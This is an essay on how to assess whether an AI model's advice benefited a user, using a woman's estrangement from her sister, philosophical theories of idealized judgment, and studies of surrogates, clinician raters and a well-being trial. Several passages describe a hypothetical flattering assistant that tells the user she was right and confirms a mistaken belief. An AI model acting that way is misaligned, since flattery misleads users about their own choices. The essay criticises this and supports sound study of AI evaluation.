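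The psychiatric studies also give some reason to doubt that powerful institutions can manufacture gratitude at will. Hospitals have great power over involuntary patients, yet 60% of those interviewed in England a year later did not give a favourable verdict. Patients whom staff had coerced most directly were also somewhat less likely to approve. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covered ten European countries, 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission at three months, compared with 64.6% of the rest.

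A flattering assistant fails the check, because it would have told Dana she was right whatever her sister had done. If she is glad in June mainly because she still believes what it told her in March, her verdict adds little evidence beyond the assistant's answer. Her verdict would be stronger evidence if she had since learned something that could have changed her mind.

### Glad of the result

Later gladness can mislead even when nobody has manipulated the person. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) with a case where the reasoning works. She was deciding between working on a paper and going to a film, saw that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. But a 14-year-old could argue in the same way that she should conceive now, because she will love the child and be glad she did it. That conclusion is plainly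 wrong, even though her prediction may well be true.

Harman thinks the mother's later preference is entirely reasonable, rather than a judgment warped by love. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still not wish her child away. She would have been glad whichever choice she made, so the reasoning would support both choices and must sometimes fail. But this doesn't rule out that either choice would have been fine.

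Harman traces the mistake to a principle called Reflection for Desires, on which you should already have a preference if you reasonably expect that you will later hold it reasonably and be no worse placed to judge. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are meant to be true and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because we come to love different people. At 14 the girl has no child to love, so she does not yet have the reason that her older self will have.

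Harman also describes parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the deaf adult the child has become. This example is more disputed because it assumes that the implant would have been better for the child, which many deaf people deny, but the example of the teenage mother is enough to refute the principle without it.

How glad someone is afterwards doesn't show whether they chose well either. In another of Harman's cases, a mother of four can barely make ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad to have been sensible if she didn't, so she would endorse the worse choice more strongly.

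All the same, Harman thinks later gladness is usually a good sign that a choice was right. Things will go better if she works on the paper, and that explains both why she should work on it and why she will be glad she did. This evidence can be defeated, for example if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

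People can often judge a choice separately from its result when asked. Some of the involuntary patients Christina Katsakou and colleagues interviewed accepted that they had needed urgent treatment and that the hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that help in the community or a shorter, voluntary stay might have been enough. A scale from wrong to right combines these judgments into one number.

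Suppose Dana joined a choir once her Sundays were free and met her partner there. She would have every reason to be glad, but that would be almost no evidence that the assistant's advice was good. A better test would be whether she would want a friend in the same position to get the same answer. The teenage mother, for example, can treasure her own child and still tell another 14-year-old to wait.

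### When experience changes the person who judges

The case for trusting Dana's later verdict was that it combines new knowledge with the same person's values. But some experiences can't give a person that knowledge without also changing their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry describes experiences that both teach a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and change their core preferences or goals.

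The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, a recorded talk, illustrated this with an offer to become a vampire. These vampires are immortal and powerful, and drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You ask your friends and family for advice, but they have all become vampires already, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. They may be sincere, but they are judging by what vampires care about.

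Your friends know what the new life is like and you don't, but they may no longer value what you value now. Harman's more everyday example is a person who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority. If this person joins the Army Reserves, they will come to value toughness and respect for authority, and will be glad they joined.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the standard gives no single answer for life-changing experiences of this kind, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. They think comparing welfare directly might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be measured on one scale.

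But most advice doesn't transform people, and people seldom change all their values at once. The recruit may have cared about sleeping well and staying close to old friends before and after joining. On those matters, the recruit later judges by the same standards as before, but with more information. Three months without her sister is unlikely to have made Dana a different person, although ten years away from her whole family might. Her verdict will be most useful on things she cared about before the quarrel and still cares about, such as having someone to ring in a crisis.

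### Which date counts

"What she thinks afterwards" is not a single standard if her verdict changes over time and there is no reason to prefer her verdict on one date over another. Dana may be glad in June, sorry at a family funeral two years later, and glad again after her sister behaves badly at the wake. In the European study, patients' approval rose overall between the first month and the third, but at the Swedish site it fell from 58% to 46%. Some of this change may come from patients dropping out between interviews.

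A preference can even reverse when nobody has learned anything that bears on which option is better. Harman discusses Derek Parfit's example of two possible operations, a very painful one on Saturday and a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, anyone would choose Sunday's. But most people who woke on Sunday unable to remember whether Saturday's operation had taken place would hope that it had, even though it was the more painful one, because then the pain would be over. Harman thinks this bias towards the future may be reasonable. If it is, a reasonable later preference can favour the option that was worse at the time of choosing.

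The same bias could affect Dana. By June, the worst of the break is behind her, while the awkward phone call that would begin a reconciliation still lies ahead. She might prefer to leave things as they are for that reason alone, even if ringing her sister in March would have led to less unhappiness overall.

When to ask depends partly on the request. Exam revision advice can be judged once the results are out, but the effects of an estrangement may take years to appear. Asking several times is better than asking once, because an answer that stays the same across months and moods is unlikely to depend on when the user was asked. When the answer changes, it helps to know why. If Dana changes her mind because she learns that her sister was ill at the time of the quarrel, her new verdict is better informed, but if she changes it because it is Christmas, there is less reason to prefer the new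 verdict to the old one.

### Whether regret is better evidence

Manufactured gratitude, attachment to how life has turned out, and relief that the worst is over all tend to make people endorse whatever happened. These influences are much less likely to make someone regret an exchange that helped, which is a reason to treat regret as stronger evidence of harm than endorsement is of benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that some advice helped half of a group of users and harmed the other half. Later, 90% of those it helped and 80% of those it harmed say they are glad they took it, and the rest say they regret it. A user who is glad then has about a 53% chance of having been helped, barely above the 50% for the whole group. A user who regrets the advice has about a 67% chance of having been harmed. Regret is more informative here because most users are glad whether the advice helped or harmed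 them.

Harman considered a principle that would give regret a similar role. If you know that you would be glad to have done something and would regret not having done it, and both attitudes would be reasonable, then you should do it. The cases about children don't count against this principle, because the person in them would be glad either way. But Harman left open whether it is true, because people might have reasonable aversions that mirror reasonable attachments. For example, an experience might be so awful that a person reasonably wishes they had chosen differently, even though they chose what was best for them. Harman considered torture but could not find a convincing example.

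Regret can be unreasonable. People sometimes regret sensible decisions that turned out badly through bad luck. Someone who leaves a violent partner may miss them badly after a month and wish they had stayed. Regret is therefore weakest as evidence of harm when the drawbacks of a good choice come before its benefits, and an early follow-up would reach many people at that point.

Later endorsement is more convincing when the person objected at the time. According to *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, many young patients who objected to compulsory treatment are later grateful for it. The review adds that such gratitude is not usually accepted in medicine as a justification for paternalism, though some writers make an exception for anorexia. Such gratitude is still stronger evidence of benefit than thanks from a patient who wanted the treatment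 all along, because a wish to defend an earlier opinion cannot explain it.

Dana liked the answer in March and is still glad of it in June. That is some evidence that it helped her, since she has had three months to regret it. But we would also expect her to be glad if the assistant had confirmed a mistake that she has had no occasion to discover. Her verdict would count for more if the assistant had pressed her to hear her sister out, and she had rated the answer poorly at the time but thanked the assistant later.

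## What the user would judge with full information and reflection

In June Dana still hasn't heard her sister's side of the quarrel, and she won't learn it just by waiting longer. With full information and reflection, she would take it into account, along with everything else that bears on her choice. Philosophers developed the idea of this idealized judgment mainly to explain what a person's good consists in. Some writers on AI have since hoped that it could also guide what a machine does for people.

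### From foresight to an ideal adviser

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick starts from the view that a person's good is whatever they desire, and objects that people often desire what they know is bad for them. One of his examples is a man who takes revenge although he knows that reconciliation is in his true interest. The man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they do too little to change what he wants now. People can also be disappointed when they get what they wanted, even if it has no bad effects.

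Sidgwick first revised the definition to count what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it. This accounts for disappointment but not for other consequences, which also have to be foreseen because revenge might be as sweet as expected and still not be worth it. Sidgwick then saw a further problem, which also affects Dana's verdict in June. A person may feel no regret because the choice itself has changed what they want and left them content with less. He therefore defined a person's good on the whole as what they would desire now, at the moment of choice, if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them.

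On the day of the quarrel, then, Dana would have to picture both a year of quiet Sundays and a year in which she rang back as vividly as she felt her anger. Sidgwick thought this definition intelligible, but so elaborate that it was odd to claim people mean it when they talk about their good. He preferred to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which adds a standard that facts alone don't supply.

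Richard Brandt tried to do without that extra standard in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He borrowed a procedure from psychotherapy, as James Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant available information, in an ideally vivid way and at a suitable time. Nothing else may influence them, including another person's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods such as relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or be produced by it, and irrational if it would fade. Brandt proposed that talk of what people rationally desire could replace talk of what is good.

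A flattering assistant breaks these rules when it says "you did the right thing," which is both evaluative language and a small reward. However long Dana talks to it, she has not put her wish for distance through Brandt's test.

But passing this test is weak evidence that satisfying a desire would do the person good. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so early and so firmly that no information will change them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that this would make it rational for an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends to still want to drink. Sennett suggests a third class, non-rational desires, which facts don't affect either way. Brandt could reply that calling a desire "rational" only means that facts and logic give no ground for criticizing it. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't show that satisfying such a desire would benefit the person.

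Any theory that asks what an informed person would want faces another problem. Someone who knew everything would not want to learn anything, but the actual, less informed person might need to learn. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, because the conditions of the test change what is being tested. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, presents Peter Railton's theory as an attempt to avoid it.

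In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about their own body, mind, history and circumstances. He then asks what this idealized person, A-plus, would want A to want if A-plus were about to be in A's actual position. What A-plus wants for themselves doesn't count.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-plus knows this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie will find clear liquids and what will happen if Lonnie doesn't drink them, so he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

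The change matters for Dana. A fully informed Dana would understand her sister's motives and might get through a family lunch without trouble, but that is little guide to whether the actual Dana should go. Railton asks what the informed Dana would want if she were about to become the actual Dana again, with the same temper and gaps in her knowledge.

### Why the idea appeals, and a version for AI

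Lonnie might enjoy every mouthful of the milk and rate it highly. Railton can still call him mistaken by appealing only to Lonnie's own wish to feel better, without relying on a list of objective goods or a doctor's values. So idealized judgment seems to offer a way to tell a satisfied user that she is wrong by her own standards, which neither a rating nor a counsellor can offer.

Railton adds a reason why the user might listen to what she would judge with full information. People who want something but wonder whether it is good for them usually suspect that they know too little about it or have been carried away by one striking feature. They would worry less if they learned that they would still want it with full information and a clear head.

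In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related target, "coherent extrapolated volition", for a future, very powerful AI. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, even though he chose box A. The full proposal extrapolates much further, to what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be careful where the extrapolation was uncertain or led to something people would hardly recognise as their own wish.

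Yudkowsky's proposal was a plan for humanity as a whole, not just for one user. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay that compares the two ideas, points out that ideal-adviser theories usually try to say what the good is, while Yudkowsky's proposal looks for an effective approximation to it. An approximation can survive some objections that would defeat a definition, if someone can work out at least roughly what the extrapolated person would say.

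### Whether one mind could compare the lives

The informed judge has to know what each option would be like to live through. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that no one could know this for every life open to them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls an example from that argument. To compare all your possible first kisses, your informed self would have to know what each would be like. But after the first few, they could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone.

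*Against utilitarianism*, an online guide to the debate, distinguishes two ways of trying to give the judge this experience. A "serial" judge lives the lives one after another and remembers them, so memories of earlier lives distort the experience of later ones. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before the next begins, which prevents this distortion but may leave verdicts from different standpoints, with no method yet for combining them.

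Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, so the same evening alone can be peaceful for one woman and desolate for another. If full information requires seeing each life as the person living it would see it, the judge needs traits that no one person can have together, and it is unclear in what sense the judge is still Dana.

Defenders have several replies. According to the same guide, Beaulieu argues in a 1997 master's thesis that enough memory would let one person appreciate very different viewpoints. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People can have favourite ice creams without being able to rank the flavours exactly. Railton allows that A-plus might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several lives are equally good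 for A.

How well these replies defend the full-information standard depends on what it is used for. The standard still looks badly underspecified as a definition of the best possible life for Dana. But she is deciding whether to speak to her sister, and she has spent decades with her sister in her life and a few months without her. She can compare those two lives tolerably well without experiencing all the others. This defends only a well-informed judgment about one choice, which is much less than Sidgwick and Railton were describing.

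### The same facts in different words

J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that a fact can be represented in many ways, that these can move the same person differently, and that nothing makes one of them the ideally vivid way. Dana could learn her sister's side from a dated list of phone calls or from a voice message in which her sister is crying. Even if both were accurate and contained the same facts, the message might move her to call her sister right away when the list would not.

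The natural reply is to give Dana both the list and the message, in different orders, until her reaction settles. Sobel describes a similar test for finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleans the person's palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time and varies the order, so that something irrelevant, such as a trace of toothpaste, doesn't decide the result. If Dana wants to ring whichever comes first, the form of the information hasn't determined her choice.

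Some reactions may never settle. Railton hoped to reach the fully informed A-plus through a series of small corrections to A's beliefs, each with a fairly definite effect on what A wants. He conceded that this works only if the order of the corrections makes no difference in the end, which he called "a big 'if'". An assistant faces this difficulty in practice because it has to choose how to word and order the information it gives. A message meant to show Dana what she would think if she were informed will also help shape what she thinks.

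### When the adviser is a stranger

Even a perfectly informed adviser might have no authority over the person advised. Kurt Norlin (1995) reports in a review of Rosati's article that one of Rosati's arguments starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Becoming fully informed would change a person enormously, and the changed person might care about other things.

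*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Xuanpu Zhuang, 2025) describes David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, although it has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. If he already loves music, his informed self would understandably send him to it, but that advice rests on his current tastes. Zhuang counts this against Railton, who wanted value to rest on facts independent of the person's own attitudes. It is much less of a problem if we only want to know what would benefit David. But if the informed David came to love music while becoming informed, and the actual David feels nothing for it, it is hard to see why the actual David should go.

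Sobel has a good answer for some cases like this. A person who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still love it at the first bite. They have no reason to find "Try it, you might like it" alien, because it appeals to what would please them as they already are. The answer works for David if he would enjoy the band when he heard it, but not if he would first have to become a different sort of person. The same distinction applies to the well-being theorists' puzzle about Dana, that arranging a reconciliation satisfies no desire she actually has. An informed adviser who recommends it is pointing out something about her if she would be happy to have her sister back once it happened, but is describing somebody else if she would have to acquire new loyalties first.

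Sobel's 1994 article also raised the possibility that the ideal self might find the actual self's life so limited and pathetic that it wished the actual self dead. Railton's question offers some protection, since the adviser has to imagine being in the actual person's position. But Railton concedes that A-plus may be psychologically unable to set aside entirely the desires that come with being A-plus. Stipulating that the adviser cares about the actual person's good would make a definition of the good circular. Someone who only wants useful advice can still make that stipulation, but the informed Dana then resembles a very knowledgeable friend, and it is less clear that her verdict has more authority than a friend's.

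Rosati argued that full-information theories identify a person with their current motivations, even though people also have ideals about what kind of person to be, which can conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies, in the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a theorist can treat such ideals as part of the person's motivations. That seems right, but somebody then has to decide how much weight to give the ideals when constructing the informed self.

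### What the corrections are for

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires determine a person's good should want to correct those desires. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading made it three o'clock, the watch could not be wrong and there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Dana's desires if they help us find out what is good for her, but then something other than her desires makes it good, and we should care about that instead. If her desires do make things good for her, that reason for correcting them disappears.

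Sobel replies that the fact to get right is what the option is like. When Dana wants life without her sister but has a false picture of that life, in a sense she doesn't want the life she will get. Informing her lets her desire respond to the life as it would actually be. The ice-cream test fits this account, because the tester works hard to give people an accurate taste of each flavour but has no independent standard for which one they ought to prefer. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

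Railton's own position is closer to Enoch's than the usual summary suggests. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that Lonnie-plus relies on, including Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones, not because Lonnie-plus wants him to drink them. On this reading, the ideal adviser is a way of pointing to those facts, and idealized judgment is evidence that someone benefited rather than what makes it true. Philosophers who wanted a definition of benefit would lose one, but this makes little difference to someone trying to help Dana, who needs good evidence either way.

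Other philosophers think that a theory based on a person's attitudes doesn't need to idealize them. Sobel describes Donald Hubin's suggestion that only actual desires for things in themselves matter, and that information merely shows how to satisfy them. Lonnie actually wants to feel better, so the clear liquids serve a desire he already has. Eden Lin argued in 2019 that we can look instead at the attitudes people actually have when they get the thing. On this view, pineapple is good for someone who has never wanted it, because they would like it when they ate it, and a doomed marriage is bad for someone who longs for it, because they would hate being in it.

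These proposals handle the standard examples much more simply. On Lin's approach, though, Dana's feelings while living with the result decide whether she benefited, so the approach has the same problem as relying on later contentment. If she is happily estranged because the assistant convinced her of something false, her actual attitude is favourable, and a theorist who thinks she has still lost out needs to explain why. A theorist who appeals to idealized judgment can at least answer that she would not be happy about it if she knew.

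### Whether there is a rational Dana to recover

Sugden's doubt that people have stable "latent" preferences is part of a wider dispute among economists. After experiments showed that people's choices depend on trivial things, many economists decided that policy should serve the preferences people would have if they made no errors. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden, criticizes this approach for treating a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. On this view, the agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist has to work out what the agent was trying to choose.

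Their criticism covered the cafeteria example that Thaler and Sunstein used to introduce nudges, in which people choose different food depending on how the cafeteria displays it. Suppose a man takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does. It is hard to say which choice is the error, since he knows how both taste and how both affect his weight. Even with more information, better logic and more self-control, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first, because his craving didn't come from bad reasoning.

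Dana could likewise both be glad she stood up for herself and miss her sister, without being mistaken about anything. An assistant that says one of these feelings shows what she "really" wants is probably making the choice for her.

But the criticism doesn't apply to every correction. If the cake contains nuts and the man is allergic to them, he has made a mistake by anyone's standard, including his own. The same is true of the man who asked for the wrong box. Recognizing these mistakes doesn't require a theory of the person's inner self, because each choice depended on a particular false belief.

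### Two informed Danas

Suppose the quarrel began when Dana lost her job and asked her sister to keep it secret. Her sister told their parents anyway because she was frightened for Dana. She still thinks she was right and would do it again. Dana hates being treated like a child, but she has also said for years that she wishes she held fewer grudges.

One reasonable procedure is to give Dana all of these facts, leave her values as they are, and ask her Railton's question: what would she want the actual Dana to want? The informed Dana understands that her sister meant well. She also sees that the same thing will happen again, and she cares more about being treated as an adult than about having company on Sundays. She would want the actual Dana to keep her distance until her sister accepts that she was wrong.

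In a second procedure, Dana gets the same facts but also becomes the more forgiving person she has long wanted to be, and then answers the same question. This Dana sees the broken promise as clumsy and loving. She remembers how it felt to be angry, but she thinks the actual Dana could bear a difficult phone call and would want her to make it.

There are serious arguments for both procedures. The first keeps the judge recognisable and doesn't improve Dana's character on her behalf. The second gives weight to an ideal that Dana herself holds, and resembles the part of Yudkowsky's formula about people being more who they wished they were. More information can't tell us which procedure to use, since both versions of Dana already have all of it. If we ask the actual Dana to choose, we are again relying on the judgment of a woman who is angry in March and perhaps wistful at Christmas. We can't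 ask an idealized Dana without first deciding how to idealize her.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values makes the general point that different ways of idealizing a person may produce different results, and there may be no further fact that makes one of them the true one. A defender could say that both answers are then acceptable, much as Railton allows for several equally good lives. One difficulty with this reply is that each of these Danas ranks one option clearly above the other.

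Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where the extrapolations agree is more useful here. Both versions of Dana think she should find out why her sister told their parents, so an assistant could reasonably encourage her to ask. They disagree about whether she should make up with her sister. An assistant that urged her to reconcile because a better-informed Dana would want it would be relying on a choice of extrapolation procedure that nobody had justified to her.

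### Correcting one belief

In a different version of the story, the sister told nobody. Dana's former employer sent a letter to their parents' house, their mother opened it, and Dana wrongly assumed that her sister had talked. If Dana broke off contact for that reason, we can be fairly confident that she would not have done so had she known the truth. The forgiving Dana and the unforgiving one would agree about this, because her sister did nothing that needed forgiving.

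Railton thought that people usually have definite answers to such limited questions, even if the full description of A-plus is vague. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. The objections are also much weaker when only one belief changes. Dana doesn't have to compare every life she might lead, and she keeps the same loyalties, so the adviser is not a stranger to her. Velleman's worry about presentation matters less too, because the correction removes the reason for her anger whether she gets it in a letter or over the phone. Nobody has to settle whether her corrected wish makes a reconciliation good for her or only indicates that it is.

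What remains of the theory is still enough to say that a satisfied user is mistaken on her own terms. It is also more practical than the full theory, because someone can often tell her the fact and see what she says. Her answer after a correction is not quite the same as the ideal one, however.

It settles much less, however. It can show that Dana's reason for leaving was bad, but she may have had other reasons, and it doesn't establish that her life would go better with her sister in it. It doesn't help with Sennett's alcoholic, who already knows the facts. If Dana hears about the letter and still prefers the quiet, the counsellor who thinks she is too isolated will have to argue for this on other grounds.

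The correction also requires someone to know the missing fact. On the day of the quarrel, the assistant had only Dana's account, which included the false belief, so it could not have worked out what she would think if she knew about the letter. But it could have noticed that her whole case rested on a guess about who had told her parents, and asked her how she knew.

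## Assessment by someone other than the user

In the version of the story with the letter, Dana's mother had opened it, so she knew the one fact that would have changed Dana's mind. Someone else may know facts like this, which is a good reason to ask them how an exchange has affected a user. But Dana's mother probably also wants her daughters to reconcile, and may find it hard to separate what is good for Dana from what she herself wants.

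Third parties differ in what they know about a user and in the standard they apply.

| Who assesses | What they know | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A relative guessing what Dana wants | Her history, habits and family | Dana's own wishes, as the relative imagines them |
| A clinician or counsellor | Many similar cases, and what Dana has told them | The norms of a profession |
| A researcher with a well-being scale | Dana's answers | Researchers choose the questions and Dana answers them |
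| Someone applying an objective list | Facts about how Dana lives | An argument about what every human life needs |
| An AI grader | Usually just the transcript | Instructions from whoever runs the grader |

Researchers can check a relative's guess about what a person wants by asking that person. Clinicians' and AI graders' verdicts are harder to check because there is no agreed list of right answers, so researchers mostly measure how far assessors agree with one another. When assessors disagree, at least some of them must be wrong or applying a different standard, but they may also share a mistake when they agree.

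### Relatives

When a patient can't make decisions, doctors in most US states turn to a relative or friend, called a surrogate, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of how well surrogates do this, which covered 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described situations such as a coma after a stroke, asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

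*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the review found surrogates were 79% accurate in scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% accurate in those involving dementia. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time, so surrogates did little better than chance in the kind of situation where families have to guess.

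Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, and discussing those wishes beforehand made no clear difference. Some individual studies are more encouraging, such as one from 1994, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In several studies, physicians were even less accurate than relatives.

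Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates may have been right about different patients than the rule was, but overall their personal knowledge made them no more accurate than a rule based on what most Americans want.

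Percentages like these can also overstate how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. In a study of hypothetical strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so someone who always answered "yes" would have done slightly better. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In this study it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

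Dana's mother might do better than this, since she would be guessing about a family quarrel she has watched for years rather than a coma. She might also be judging what is good for Dana instead of predicting what Dana would choose. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of 26 experienced surrogates said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Someone who is poor at predicting what Dana wants could still be a good judge of what would help her. The accuracy studies can't test this because they compare surrogates' answers only with the patient's own choice.

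### Clinicians

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 AI responses involving serious mental health situations (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, whereas two people answering "yes" or "no" at random would agree about half the time. Despite their disagreements, they found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

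In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why experts disagree. Three psychiatrists practised with a shared scoring guide for 90 minutes. They then rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health prompts on eight qualities, including empathy and likelihood of harm, using a scale from 1 to 5. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the replies. The rest came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. They disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations and suicide, and least about those involving ADHD.

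In interviews, one psychiatrist said they first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that would not. A second worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third cared most about cultural context and wanted replies to state outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 for respecting the limits of an AI's role, the third gave it 2 in 96% of cases, so a developer who trained on the average would be using a score that neither of them believed was right.

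A sample of three is too small to show how common each of these views is among psychiatrists. The 27% figure may also exaggerate the problem, because if most replies were of similar quality, there was little real difference to detect. On average, a score was about half a point from the mean of the three.

Clinicians agree much more when the questions are narrower. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians checked 90 simulated conversations for specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. Their agreement was 0.77 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company whose staff ran the study, and had trained on the rating form, so a more varied group might agree less.

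These clinicians judged whether the chatbot had followed good practice. Their agreement doesn't show that following it helps people, although for suicide risk the researchers could base the form on clinical guidelines and earlier research. No comparable guideline covers whether a woman should ring her sister, so counsellors assessing Dana's exchange would probably disagree more, as the three psychiatrists did. They would also lack important information because, as the third psychiatrist pointed out, someone reading a reply doesn't know how isolated the user is or whom else they might consult.

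### Well-being scales

A researcher can ask Dana standard questions about her mood, sleep and social life before and after she gets the advice. Neither of them has to judge the advice, which is an advantage over asking Dana to rate it. But someone other than Dana has decided which parts of her life to ask about and how to combine her answers. If she has lost a sister and doesn't mind, her score may not change.

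Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, used such scales in a randomised trial of 2,302 UK adults, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Participants answered questions about depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, work, social life and mood before the conversation, straight afterwards and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score.

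At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of people who had discussed a hobby. High-stakes advice was about as likely to be followed as low-stakes advice. Straight after the conversation, the problem group had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but there was no detectable difference by the follow-up.

The researchers also asked whether the advice had made participants feel better. People who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, but the gap was just as large in the hobby group. Perhaps people who act on suggestions also tend to report feeling better, whatever the suggestions were. This result is another reason to be cautious about users' later endorsements.

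The lack of a lasting gain neither shows that the advice was harmful nor rules out harm. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so comparing the groups would not reveal a benefit or harm that both kinds of conversation produced equally. A large average difference between the groups is unlikely, since the plausible range was −0.07 to 0.04 on the combined score. But the average difference could be small even if some people got worse, as long as others got better.

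Luettgau and colleagues looked for such people using short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. In every condition, including the hobby group, about 6–8% had deteriorated noticeably by the follow-up. Mental health changes for many reasons over a few weeks, so without the hobby group it would have been easy to blame the advice for every case.

The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If the trial's conversations were seriously distorting at that rate, we would expect only one or two cases among the roughly 2,000 people who discussed a problem. The researchers also added a filter that replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. Without it, 22 people would have seen at least one. Each participant had only one short conversation, whereas many of the most worrying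 Claude conversations were very long.

Some effects take longer than three weeks or don't appear on a general scale. Dana might score about the same three weeks after the quarrel as before it and only become lonely later. Similarly, someone the AI persuaded to retrain for a better job might feel no happier until they got one.

### Objective lists and patients' survival

An assessor with an objective list doesn't need the user to report feeling better or worse. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities, things that a just society should make every person able to do or be. They include bodily health, play, affiliation with other people, and practical reason, which covers thinking critically about how to live. The list concerns what people are able to do, and they decide whether to do it, so someone who fasts by choice is in a different position from someone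 who has no food.

The list's verdict on Dana is less obvious than the counsellor's. If she could ring her sister tomorrow and prefers not to, she may have lost no capability, however few people she sees. She is worse off on this list if her sister would no longer answer, or if months of flattery have made her less able to question her own side of a story. Nussbaum also meant the list mainly as a guide to what governments owe their citizens, so it wasn't designed to score one person's choices.

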